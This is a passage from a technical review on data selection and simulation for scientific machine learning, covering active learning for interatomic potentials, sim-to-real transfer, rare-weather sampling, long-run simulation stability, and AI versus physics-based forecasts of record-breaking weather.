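
Adding two hydrogen compounds to ALIGNN's training data improved its predictions for hydrogen, while adding hundreds of thousands of compounds without hydrogen made them worse. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than the number. Developers can choose which new examples to label, or simulate cases missing from their data.

### Choosing which examples to label

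In many sciences, examples are easy to produce but hard to label. A chemist can write down millions of arrangements of atoms, but finding the energy of each one takes a quantum-mechanical calculation. When only some examples can be labelled, active learning selects those most likely to improve the model. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, describes a loop of four steps: generate candidates, select some, calculate their labels, and update the model.

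To select new data, researchers score each candidate. For an uncertainty score, they train several copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how much the copies' predictions for the candidate disagree. A novelty score measures how much the candidate differs from the existing examples. In *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026), researchers start with 30 labelled structures and add 15 per round until they have 105. Their diversity method sorts the unlabelled structures into 15 clusters and selects the structure nearest each cluster's centre. Their hybrid method weights uncertainty at 0.6 and diversity at 0.4.

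Uncertainty scores can miss serious errors. The five networks trained without strong storms all greatly underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength, so a developer checking for disagreement between them would have had little warning.

Merchant and colleagues' 2023 search for new crystals is the best-known use of the loop. They generated candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used neural networks to predict which would be stable. They checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations and added the results to the training set. Over six rounds, the share of checked structures that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80%, and the networks' typical energy error fell from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. The search found 2.2 million structures more stable than the known alternatives, and 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared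 with one another. But the training set grew greatly over those rounds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing data well and how much from having more of it. The loop also favoured candidates that looked stable, which are not always the ones that would improve the network most.

Developers can also select data by discarding examples they already have. Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that pruning a dataset with a good ranking of its examples could make error fall faster than a power law as the pruned set grows, and they observed this on three image datasets. In their theory, it is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce. Most of the strong rankings they compared needed a label for every image, so pruning with them reduces training time but not labelling.

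Cubuk (2025), in *Scaling Up Deep Learning for Computational Materials Discovery*, argues that active learning does not improve results on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet but is indispensable in applications such as self-driving cars. This is plausible because a random training sample already matches the test mix on a benchmark, whereas rare cases in an application may matter far more than their share of the data. Cubuk, who worked on the 2023 search, adds that networks with unprecedented accuracy in predicting formation energy have not made the search for stable materials more efficient.

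### Selected and random structures at equal cost

A fair test gives the same model the same number of labels, chosen in two ways. Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026) ran this test on carbon, silicon and table salt at pressures of up to about a million atmospheres in *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They further trained Allegro-OAM-L, a network already trained on many materials, on 100, 250, 500 or 800 structures of each substance.

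Their method uses novelty, not uncertainty. It describes the surroundings of each atom with a list of numbers called a fingerprint. The fingerprints of all the structures accepted so far form a cloud of points, and the determinant of their covariance matrix Σ grows with the volume of that cloud. For each candidate, the researchers calculated

ΔH = log det Σ(with the candidate) − log det Σ(without it)

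and accepted the candidate if ΔH was above 0.001, which means that it enlarged the determinant by at least about 0.1%. They generated candidates by simulating moving atoms, with an extra force that pushed the atoms towards surroundings unlike one another's. The random set came from the same kind of simulation without the extra force or the filter.

They tested on a held-out part of the selected pool, which contains many distorted structures, and on an independent set of structures at or near equilibrium, the kind that would occur in most simulations. Each cell below gives the error after training on 800 selected structures, then the error after training on 800 random ones.

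| Substance | Energy error, selected pool (meV per atom) | Energy error, near equilibrium (meV per atom) | Force error, near equilibrium (meV per ångström) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 4.2 / 42.8 | 6.4 / 10.2 | 61.9 / 40.5 |
| Silicon | 1.3 / 3.8 | 1.8 / 2.5 | 34.2 / 33.1 |
| Salt | 0.4 / 2.6 | 0.7 / 3.2 | 7.6 / 11.7 |

The tenfold gain for carbon was measured on a test set that resembles the selected training data, so the 1.4- to 4.6-fold gains in energy predictions near equilibrium are a better guide.

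A learning curve can flatten because of how the training data were chosen, even when the network has not reached its error floor. On the selected pool's test set, the carbon energy error stayed at about 43 meV per atom from 500 randomly sampled structures onward. The same network kept improving when trained on selected structures, from 12.5 meV per atom at 100 structures to 4.2 at 800. For salt, adding random data raised the error, from 1.8 at 100 structures to 2.6 at 800. Wang and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates, which add little information and bias the network towards the arrangements they repeat.

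Selected data made the model less accurate on common cases. The error in carbon forces near equilibrium was about 50% higher than with random data, even though the training weighted low-energy structures six times as heavily as highly distorted ones. Wang and colleagues then replaced 160 of the 800 selected structures with ordinary ones. Near equilibrium, the energy error stayed the same and the force error fell from 61.9 to 51.0, closing about half of the gap with random data. But on the distorted structures, the force error rose from 84 to 219, not far below the 268 with random data. With a fixed budget, adding ordinary structures means removing unusual ones, so the right mixture depends on what the model is for.

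Selection is also favoured by a comparison described in *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), in which active learning needed 600 structures to reach about the same error as another method did with 1,400.

Giving existing extremes more weight in training takes less work than collecting new ones, but it can make forecasts worse at detecting extremes. *TailWeather* (2026) left FourCastNet unchanged and trained a small network to correct its final forecasts, with more weight on places and days with extreme weather. The correction cut the RMSE of wind forecasts seven days ahead by 30% to 55%. Yet the corrected forecasts were worse at detecting extreme events at every forecast length, for every hazard and in every test year. The experiment was deliberately small, and its results don't explain why detection got worse.

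### Learning from simulated materials

Selection can only choose among available examples. Image researchers often enlarge a small dataset by adding rotated or recoloured copies of its images, but *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (2026) explains why this works badly for hurricanes. Storms spin anticlockwise in the Northern Hemisphere and clockwise in the Southern, so flipping an image makes the storm spin the wrong way for its hemisphere. Each altered copy also still resembles the original storm.

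Simulation can produce new cases. Developers usually train a model on a large simulated database first and then continue its training on a few real measurements. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real transfer learning in expanding computational materials databases*, a study led by Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, measured how error on real materials changes as the simulated database grows. With the number of real measurements fixed, they expected this form:

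error = K/n^α + C

Here n is the number of simulated examples, and K, α and C are fitted. C, called the transfer gap, is the error that remains with unlimited simulation. The formula has the same shape as the learning curve of a fixed model, but C also depends on how well the simulation matches reality.

The three tasks were predicting the properties of polymers, how well polymers mix with solvents, and the electrical conductivity of inorganic compounds. The third task started from thermal conductivities, so it tests transfer from one measured property to another. The table shows one of the four polymer properties, the refractive index.

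| Quantity predicted | Source data | Real measurements | Exponent α | Error left after ten times the source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index of polymers | about 70,000 simulated polymers | 234 | 0.0145 | 97% |
| Polymer–solvent mixing | 9,575 simulated pairs | 1,190 | 0.035 | 92% |
| Electrical conductivity | 5,910 measured thermal conductivities | 3,640 | 0.084 | 82% |

In all three fits, C was practically zero, so the formula implies that enough source data would remove the error. But the exponents are so small that this limit has little practical meaning. At an exponent of 0.035, halving the error would take about 450 million times as many simulations. The curves are also too shallow to rule out a floor just below the present error.

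The density of polymers shows how much the estimated limit depends on the fit. When Minami and colleagues varied only the simulations, the error appeared to be heading for zero. When they also varied m, the number of real measurements, they obtained

error = (0.0192 + 0.338/n^0.265)/m^0.239 + 0.0535

The calculated error with 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements is 0.061, and unlimited simulation would lower it only to 0.058. With those amounts of data, one more measurement would reduce the error about as much as 221 more simulations. In the mixing task, the equivalent was about 109 simulations. A laboratory can compare these ratios with its own costs to decide which kind of data to buy.

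Better simulations seem to give larger gains. Simulated refractive indices and densities agreed closely with measurements, and prediction error on both kept falling as the database grew. The simulations overestimated heat capacity because they ignored quantum effects, and prediction error on that property fell more slowly after about 10,000 polymers. Simulated thermal conductivity had large random variation, and prediction error on it levelled off at about the same point.

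The average again hid differences between groups. In the mixing task, more simulations clearly helped with polystyrenes and four other classes of polymer but hardly at all with polyacrylamides, which had only 29 measurements. Minami and colleagues caution that so few measurements make it hard to train the model or judge whether it improved. In the conductivity task, more data helped with compounds that obey the Wiedemann–Franz law, which relates thermal and electrical conductivity in metals, but not with compounds that deviate from it. Minami and colleagues recommend running more simulations for the groups that improve and changing the simulation method for the others. A follow-up, *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025), reports that models trained first on simulations beat models trained only on measurements in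 all 13 property tasks where both kinds of data existed.

### Manufacturing rare weather

A physics-based weather simulator can produce extremes that nobody has recorded, but they are as rare in the simulation as in nature. Researchers would have to simulate several thousand years to see a once-in-1,000-years heatwave a few times.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, concentrated most of their computation on simulations likely to produce a heatwave. They started 400 parallel simulations of one summer in PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. At set times, they scored each simulation by its progress towards a heatwave, duplicated the high-scoring ones and ended the low-scoring ones. The method corrects for the copying, so its estimate of how often such heatwaves occur stays unbiased.

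Earlier versions of the method scored a run by its current temperature, which poorly predicts heatwaves that depend on how pressure systems move over the following weeks. Lancelin and colleagues trained an AI emulator, a fast imitation of the PlaSim simulator, on 100 years of the simulator's output and used the emulator's forecasts as the score. They then checked the method against 50,000 ordinary simulations.

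With 400 runs, the AI-guided method correctly estimated the frequency of heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, down to events expected once in 50,000 years. Ordinary simulation with 400 runs was reliable only down to events expected about once in 50 years, and scoring by current temperature produced a false upper limit on heatwaves beyond about once in 100 years. For the rarest events, the AI-guided method typically needed about a hundredth of the computation, although by one measure the reduction for France was only 10- to 25-fold. When the emulator generated 50,000 summers, its frequencies were wrong even for events expected once a decade. A model that cannot produce rare events reliably can still help identify which physical simulations are heading towards one.

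Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, built single storms to order. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Nova Scotia in 2022, whereas Hurricane Sandy turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections and lets a computer calculate how any change in the starting conditions alters the forecast. They defined a loss with three parts:

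- the gap between the forecast pressure near Sandy's landfall point and a very low target
- a penalty for large changes to the starting conditions
- a penalty for rapid changes in the first forecast hour, which suppresses noise

They then adjusted the starting conditions 1,000 times to reduce the loss, much as training adjusts a model's parameters.

After the changes, the simulated Fiona turned sharply west and merged with a trough of low pressure in the jet stream. The storm's central pressure reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy and 976 for the unaltered forecast of Fiona. The same procedure turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms like Sandy, with pressures from 922 to 936 hPa.

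These storms are possible in the model, but there is no estimate of how likely they are. None of 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting conditions came close to the altered Fiona. That storm needed a trough about as cold as any that weather balloons had measured over Virginia at that time of year. Its strength also depends on how heavily the researchers chose to penalize changes to the starting conditions. The pressure fell to 896 hPa with no penalty, but only to 950 hPa with ten times the standard penalty.

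*Extremes on Rewind* (2026) uses an AI model to work backwards from a chosen extreme, such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, and generate 1,000 different 66-hour weather sequences that end in it. Some of the sequences may not be physically realistic.

### From simulated storms to trained forecasters

Weather models already train on simulated data. *MAUSAM* (2025) lists climate simulations among Aurora's training data. But those simulations mostly show ordinary weather, and training on extreme events simulated on purpose is much less advanced.

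In *NWP-Based Deep Learning for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction*, Kieu, Luong and Nguyen (2025) trained a network to estimate a storm's strength from a map of the atmosphere. They used 14,400 snapshots from ten-day simulations of idealized hurricanes on a two-kilometre grid, varying the physical approximations to obtain different storms. The network doesn't predict how a storm will develop, and its test storms came from the same simulator as its training storms.

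Lancelin and colleagues only proposed using their heatwaves to train and check emulators, and Hakim and Agrawal likewise left training on their storms to future work. In April 2026, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that researchers at the University of Chicago and New York University had found that training on as few as five modelled extremes could substantially improve an AI model's prediction of gray swans. This agrees with the effect of two hydrogen compounds on ALIGNN, but a news report is weak evidence until others can examine the test, including how the added extremes affected forecasts of ordinary weather.

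Any forecaster trained this way would inherit the simulator's errors. NeuralGCM's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and its unaltered forecast kept Fiona's pressure at 976 hPa or higher when the real storm was at 930 to 935. Hakim and Agrawal concede that this may be why changes to the jet stream mattered more in their results than changes to the hurricane. Lancelin and colleagues checked their heatwaves only against PlaSim, in an unchanging climate, and did not address how closely PlaSim's extremes match real ones. Training on more simulations would make a forecaster reproduce such errors more closely, and testing it on simulated storms wouldn't reveal them.

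Training on hundreds of once-in-1,000-years heatwaves may also lead a forecasting model to predict them too often, causing false alarms. Lancelin and colleagues' method gives the probability of each kind of event, so a developer could give the simulated cases less weight, but the manufactured hurricanes come without these probabilities.

### Knowing which cases are missing

All these methods also need someone to say what to look for. Lancelin and colleagues had to choose a region, a week and a temperature before guiding simulations towards a heatwave, and Hakim and Agrawal had to name a place on the coast. Even a novelty score ranks only the candidates someone has generated. Wang and colleagues began their carbon search from 12 known crystal forms, and their filter couldn't select a form their simulations never reached.

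Hydrogen was easy to restore because Li and colleagues had removed it on purpose. But developers wouldn't know to simulate more examples of a tumour type that their labels don't distinguish from other types. They first have to find the failure, often by observing the model's mistakes in use.

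## Tests in which a model runs on its own output

Some failures appear only when a model runs for many steps. A weather model that predicts six hours ahead makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, and after the first step its input is its own previous prediction. A molecular simulation does the same with atom positions, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. The model was trained only on inputs from the dataset, but in a long run almost every input contains its earlier errors.

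One very bad prediction among 100,000 hardly changes the average error in an ordinary test, but in a simulation it can move the system into a state unlike any in the training data. The next prediction is more likely to be bad too, and the errors can grow until the rest of the run is useless.

If each step independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting such a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

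| Steps | Chance of a failure at 1 in 100,000 per step | Chance of a failure at 1 in 10 million per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

A test set of 10,000 examples would probably include no such failure, and a training set of that size would probably miss an equally rare kind of case. Real steps aren't independent, because each state resembles the one before it, and failures tend to concentrate in certain materials or conditions. But the calculation shows why a low average error is poor evidence that a long simulation will succeed.

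### Simulating molecules

An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes as that atom moves. A simulation calculates the forces, moves the atoms for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats, so one picosecond takes about 1,000 steps.

Chemists used to choose between slow quantum-mechanical calculations and fast, rough formulas that treat chemical bonds much like springs. A learned interatomic potential is a model, usually a neural network, trained to reproduce the quantum results. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials from a users perspective* (Leimeroth, 2025) describes these potentials as being as accurate as quantum calculations and nearly as fast as the formulas. The force-field experiments showed that the potentials' one-step errors fall as a power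 law with more data.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, tested whether lower one-step error leads to better simulations. They trained each of nine potentials on about 1,000, 10,000 and 90,000 arrangements of 64 water molecules, then ran five 500-picosecond simulations with each trained model. They counted a simulation as stable until the distances between its atoms differed greatly from the normal pattern. The table gives results for five of the nine potentials, with the training sets in order of size.

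| Potential | Force error (meV per ångström) | Average stable time (picoseconds, at most 500) |
|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 5.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 6, 25, 20 |
| DimeNet | 3.5, 1.4, 1.7 | 4, 30, 36 |
| DeepPot-SE | 6.7, 5.8, 5.9 | 108, 247, 500 |
| SphereNet | 27.5, 16.1, 14.8 | 385, 500, 500 |
| NequIP | 1.4, 1.5, 1.4 | 500, 500, 500 |

With the largest training set, GemNet-T had about an eighth of DeepPot-SE's force error, yet its simulations collapsed after 20 picoseconds while DeepPot-SE's ran to the end. More data made DeepPot-SE much more stable but hardly changed its force error, so force error alone would not have revealed the improvement. SphereNet's simulations were stable, but its error in how fast water molecules spread was almost as large as the true value.

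Collapses were sudden and could follow a long stable stretch. A few atoms reached an impossible arrangement, the potential predicted enormous forces on them, and the disturbance quickly spread to the whole system. Shorter time steps didn't help GemNet-T, which suggests that its predicted forces caused the collapses, rather than the way the simulation moved the atoms.

More training data didn't help GemNet-T, possibly because all of it came from one simulation of water at room temperature. A larger sample contained more ordinary arrangements but almost no distorted ones. Fu and colleagues suggest adding distorted arrangements. They cite another study, whose data included such arrangements, in which GemNet became more stable as its training set grew. This resembles the hydrogen result.

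Vita and Schwalbe-Koda (2023), in *Data Efficiency and Extrapolation Trends in Neural Network Interatomic Potentials*, compared published potentials trained on one small molecule at 300 kelvin and tested at up to 1,200 kelvin. The lower a potential's test error at 300 kelvin, the more slowly its error grew with temperature, and very different designs followed roughly the same trend. Two potentials first trained on 8.9 million other configurations did better than this trend predicted.

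Once errors were low, they were no longer useful for predicting how long simulations would last. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda trained many versions of NequIP and MACE, another potential, with similar errors at 300 kelvin. They ran 30 simulations of each at 1,600 kelvin and found no clear connection between the error and how long the simulations lasted. The flatness of the training loss was a better predictor. They measured it by shifting the parameters slightly in random directions and recording how much the loss rose. Simulations usually lasted longer with versions whose loss rose less. This measure needs no new test data, but it failed for one group of MACE versions, and the simulations covered one molecule for at most six picoseconds.

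### Large general-purpose potentials

Newer potentials cover most of the periodic table, so a chemist can use them without training one for each material. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) ran six of them on about 1,500 minerals whose structures are known from experiments. Each simulation lasted 50 picoseconds at the temperature and pressure of the original measurement. They counted a simulation as a failure if it broke down or if a predicted property was off by more than 100%.

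Orb and MatterSim never failed, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed more than 85% of the time. MACE and SevenNet failed on about 5% of minerals at extreme temperatures and pressures, but on about 25% of minerals with partly filled atomic sites, which are scarce in the training data. Energy and force errors early in a run poorly predicted whether it would fail later.

Even models with perfect scores may still have rare failures. No failures in roughly 1,470 runs of 50,000 steps is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure chance of about 4 in 100 million per step. At that rate, about a third of simulations lasting 10 million steps would fail. Harsher conditions can reveal failures sooner. *MP-ALOE* (2025) compares training datasets using a test that simulates 100 structures under increasingly extreme conditions, including pressures of up to about a million atmospheres.

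Mannan and colleagues also tested two potentials trained on much larger datasets, UMA and MACE-OMAT. Both completed every simulation, but their density errors averaged 5.3% and 6.9%, compared with the 2% to 3% that is acceptable in practical work. UMA had trained on about 500 million structures, yet its error for Young's modulus (a material's stiffness when stretched) averaged 79%. Among the potentials that usually ran without breaking down, only Orb did worse on stiffness. More data therefore seems to have prevented crashes better than it prevented wrong answers. Users also have less reason to suspect an error when a simulation finishes normally.

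Some of the density error comes from the quantum calculations that the potentials are trained to reproduce. On ten minerals, the average error was 2.5% for those calculations and 5.2% for the potentials. Rare combinations of elements add to the error. The potentials were usually less accurate for bonds between pairs of elements that appeared less often in the training data, and most accurate for bonds with oxygen, which is very common there.

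*MOFSimBench* (2025) found that training data affected stability much more than architecture did in 50-picosecond simulations of 100 metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals made of metal atoms and organic molecules.

### Energy surfaces that are too soft

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found that the potentials M3GNet, CHGNet and an early version of MACE systematically underestimated the forces on atoms far from their stable positions. A material's energy can be pictured as a landscape, with stable arrangements of atoms at the bottoms of valleys and steeper slopes corresponding to stronger forces. Most of the training data came from near the valley bottoms, and the potentials made the slopes higher up too shallow.

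The researchers compared predicted and quantum-calculated forces for 1,000 compounds absent from the training data, using ten high-energy arrangements of each. All three potentials underestimated the forces in more than 90% of the compounds. They also mostly underestimated the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts. By the standard formula for reaction rates, a barrier 0.30 electronvolts too low makes an ion move about 100,000 times too fast at room temperature, so a simulation of a battery material could run smoothly and still be badly wrong.

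Because the error has a consistent direction, a little extra data can correct part of it. For one lithium compound, Deng and colleagues multiplied all of CHGNet's forces by a single number, fitted to one high-energy arrangement. This lowered the average force error from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström. Training every parameter further on ten arrangements lowered it to 0.125, about a third below the original error. They estimate that the single-number correction would remove about 15% of the force error across the 1,000 compounds.

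This repair needs few resources, but it is narrow. Deng and colleagues tested it on other arrangements of the same compound and measured force error, not simulation stability, and the water experiments show that lower force error does not always make simulations more stable. Further training on one kind of material can also limit a potential's use. *MOFSimBench* includes a version of MACE trained further on metal–organic frameworks. This version rarely produced large errors, but it covered too few elements to simulate several of the test structures, and it succeeded on only 68% of the full set.

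Deng and colleagues report that scaling up the original data to 89 million structures also reduced softening in the potential from Merchant and colleagues' crystal search, but didn't eliminate it.

### Ten-day weather forecasts

Weather models rarely collapse within ten days, but their errors usually grow gradually. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) tested whether the benefits of scale at six hours last through 40 steps. They used the family of networks that Subramanian and colleagues had trained on single six-hour steps. They started forecasts every 12 hours in the held-out years, ran them for 240 hours, and fitted a separate power law at each forecast length.

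At six hours, the combined error followed a power law in computation almost perfectly. The exponent moved towards zero as forecasts grew longer, so the same proportional increase in computation reduced the error by a smaller percentage. The power law fitted worst at around 190 to 200 hours and better again by 240, but the exponent stayed much closer to zero than at six hours. Some of this decline in gains is probably unavoidable, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny errors in the starting conditions grow whatever the size of the model.

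Subramanian and colleagues found that networks trained with more computation had lower errors out to 240 hours, although the improvement began to level off at the largest amounts.

When Kiefer and colleagues related error to the amount of data processed, the power law held for most variables but broke down for north–south wind near the ground in forecasts more than about 180 hours ahead. When they related error to computation, the fit was also poor at long range for humidity high in the atmosphere, some temperatures, and the heights of several pressure levels. Where the fit is poor, a developer can't use the scaling law to predict how much those forecasts would improve, even if the law fits the combined error closely. A poor fit doesn't mean that more data made the forecasts worse.

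### Remedies and their evidence

One remedy is to train the model over several steps, feeding each prediction back as the next input and learning from the error over the whole sequence. This way, the model trains on its own imperfect outputs. Subramanian and colleagues did this with four-step sequences during the last 5% of training, and it lowered the error over 36 hours at every training length they tried. It also reduced RMSE in ten-day forecasts.

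But the forecasts became smoother, because minimising average error over several steps pushes a network closer to the mean of the possible outcomes. This training can therefore reduce average error while making forecasts of rare extremes worse. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a loss that penalises missing detail separately. It kept the forecasts sharper with little change in RMSE, but they didn't test whether it improved forecasts of extremes.

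The total energy of an isolated system stays constant. A molecular potential obeys this law if its forces are the slopes of a single energy function. Predicting forces directly is faster but doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved. Fu and colleagues compared GemNet-T, which conserves energy, with GemNet-dT, a closely related design that doesn't. On a small protein fragment, GemNet-T completed all six simulations of five nanoseconds, and GemNet-dT completed none. On a lithium battery material, both remained stable and GemNet-dT was 2.6 times faster. On water, neither remained stable for long.

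Conserving energy therefore helps stability in some cases but doesn't guarantee it, and Orb's perfect completion record shows that it isn't always necessary. It may matter more for accuracy. Mannan and colleagues suspect that Orb predicts stiffness badly because its directly predicted forces don't come from a consistent energy function. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe a compromise in which a model trains on direct forces first, to save compute, and then on forces derived from the energy.

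Monitoring energy during a run is a limited check because the simulation tracks the potential's own estimate of the energy, which can stay constant and still be wrong. Fu and colleagues rejected energy drift as a measure of stability partly because it wasn't comparable between potentials.

Another option is to stop when the model is uncertain, calculate the correct forces with quantum mechanics, add them to the training set, and continue. If the uncertainty warning caught nine out of ten failures before they spread, the chance of a spoiled run of 100,000 steps would fall from 63% to about 10% in the example with a failure chance of 1 in 100,000 per step. If the warning also interrupted one step in 1,000 unnecessarily, the run would need about 100 quantum calculations, compared with 100,000 if every step used quantum mechanics.

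Fu and colleagues recommend using a model's uncertainty to decide what data to collect, but they don't test this, so their experiments don't show how many failures an uncertainty warning would catch. Because collapses begin with a few atoms and spread quickly, the simulation would probably have to check the uncertainty for each atom at nearly every step. Estimating uncertainty from the disagreement among several copies of the potential would also multiply the computation, and the copies could all be wrong in the same way, as with Hurricane Lee.

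## Comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather

Few laboratories have the resources to retrain a weather model for a test, so most evidence on real extremes comes from comparing the forecasts of already trained models with the weather that followed. Two such comparisons from 2026 appear to disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that the physics-based HRES model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that newer AI models located tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's ensemble, a set of about 50 physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different conditions to give a range of outcomes.

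| | Zhang and colleagues | *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Local records over land in 2018 and 2020 | 178 tropical cyclones in 2021–2023 and 2025 |
| AI models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with one forecast each | GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with about 50 forecasts each |
| Physics-based rival | HRES, a single forecast | ECMWF's ensemble |
| Main scores | Errors in temperature and wind speed | Position of the storm and its peak wind |

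### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues counted a temperature or a high wind as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month, so a mild January day could be a heat record if no January there in those years had been as warm. Across 244,450 land grid points outside Antarctica, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. A single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

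The comparison also included operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from ECMWF's live estimate of the atmosphere instead of ERA5. Over all land weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest in the first few days. The same pattern appeared in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

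The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The physics-based model, HRES, had nearly the same error on cold records whatever the margin and underestimated heat and wind only slightly. Zhang and colleagues compare the AI models' behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

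The AI models also tended to forecast records at the same places and times as one another. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models make errors on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Accurate models would agree too, so the correlation is only modest evidence of shared errors. Still, a forecaster shouldn't treat agreement among the three as three independent forecasts.

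### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on cases where an extreme event occurred favours models that predict too many extremes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, comparing the best possible forecast with a biased one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all outcomes, the best forecast had an average error of 0.64 and the biased one 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

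The same selection penalises GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, because each estimates the mean of the likely outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is 30 degrees, and actual temperatures follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The forecast is right on average over all such days. But the days above 33 degrees average 34.6, so the forecast is 4.6 degrees too low for them. It is 7.1 degrees too low for days above 36, and 9.8 for days above 39. The error grows almost linearly with the threshold, even though the forecast has no cap and cannot be improved.

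*Beyond the record* gives a general proof of this effect for a fixed forecast situation. Real test sets mix many situations, so the proof doesn't show how much of the growth in Zhang and colleagues' results comes from selection. The proof does show that the growth alone can't establish a cap.

The effect also appears in ECMWF's own forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of the heat records of 2022, and so had a much smaller error on them. Although both come from the same physics-based forecasting system, someone who judged them on records alone would wrongly conclude that averaging the ensemble had damaged its physics.

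To avoid this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. This works because a good forecast is right on average over all the days on which it predicts 40 degrees, whereas a forecast that exaggerates is too high on those days. Across all cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, HRES again had the smaller error. HRES also had a better trade-off between missed records and false alarms.

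The check covers one AI model and far fewer cases than the main test. *Beyond the record* repeats it on a coarser grid with the ERA5-based versions of all three AI models, and the result depends on which dataset is used as ground truth. When GraphCast and HRES both predicted a heat record two days ahead, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 versus 1.31 degrees), but HRES had the smaller error against ECMWF's operational analysis (0.90 versus 1.09 degrees).

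*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* avoids the dilemma with a different method, which turns each single forecast into a range of outcomes based on what followed similar forecasts from the same model at the same place. If days with a forecast of 36 degrees often reached 39, the range includes 39. Scored this way, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and forecast length. The AI forecasts therefore seem to contain useful information about records even when the predicted values are too mild. But the method fits its ranges to the same year that it scores, so the result shows the best a forecaster could do with GraphCast rather than what one would have achieved in 2020.

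### Which data counts as the truth

Most grid points have no thermometer, so all these studies compare forecasts with an estimate of the weather. One estimate is ERA5, and another is the operational analysis, which HRES starts its forecasts from and which uses a newer version of the physics-based model and a finer grid than ERA5. Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of scoring each model against its own source, which is ERA5 for the standard AI models and the operational analysis for HRES.

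*Beyond the record* measures how much this matters. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) of forecasts made two days ahead for the records that ERA5 shows for 2020. For each type of record, the two rows differ only in the data used to measure the error.

| Records | Error measured against | HRES | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (degrees) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Heat (degrees) | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
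| Cold (degrees) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| Cold (degrees) | Operational analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Wind (metres per second) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| Wind (metres per second) | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, each kind of model has the smaller error when scored against the data it starts from. The two estimates of the weather, ERA5 and the operational analysis, also disagree about which records occurred. Of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 for 2020 on this grid, only 2,548 are also records in the operational analysis. For wind, HRES has the smaller error whichever estimate serves as the truth. The wind figures are therefore the part of Zhang and colleagues' result that depends least on the choice of estimate, though the forecaster's dilemma still affects them.

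Zhang and colleagues have a partial answer for temperature. They also compared the operational GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, using the operational analysis as ground truth for all three, and HRES again scored better. This test should, if anything, have favored GraphCast, because its developers had further trained that version on operational analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

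### Newer models on records

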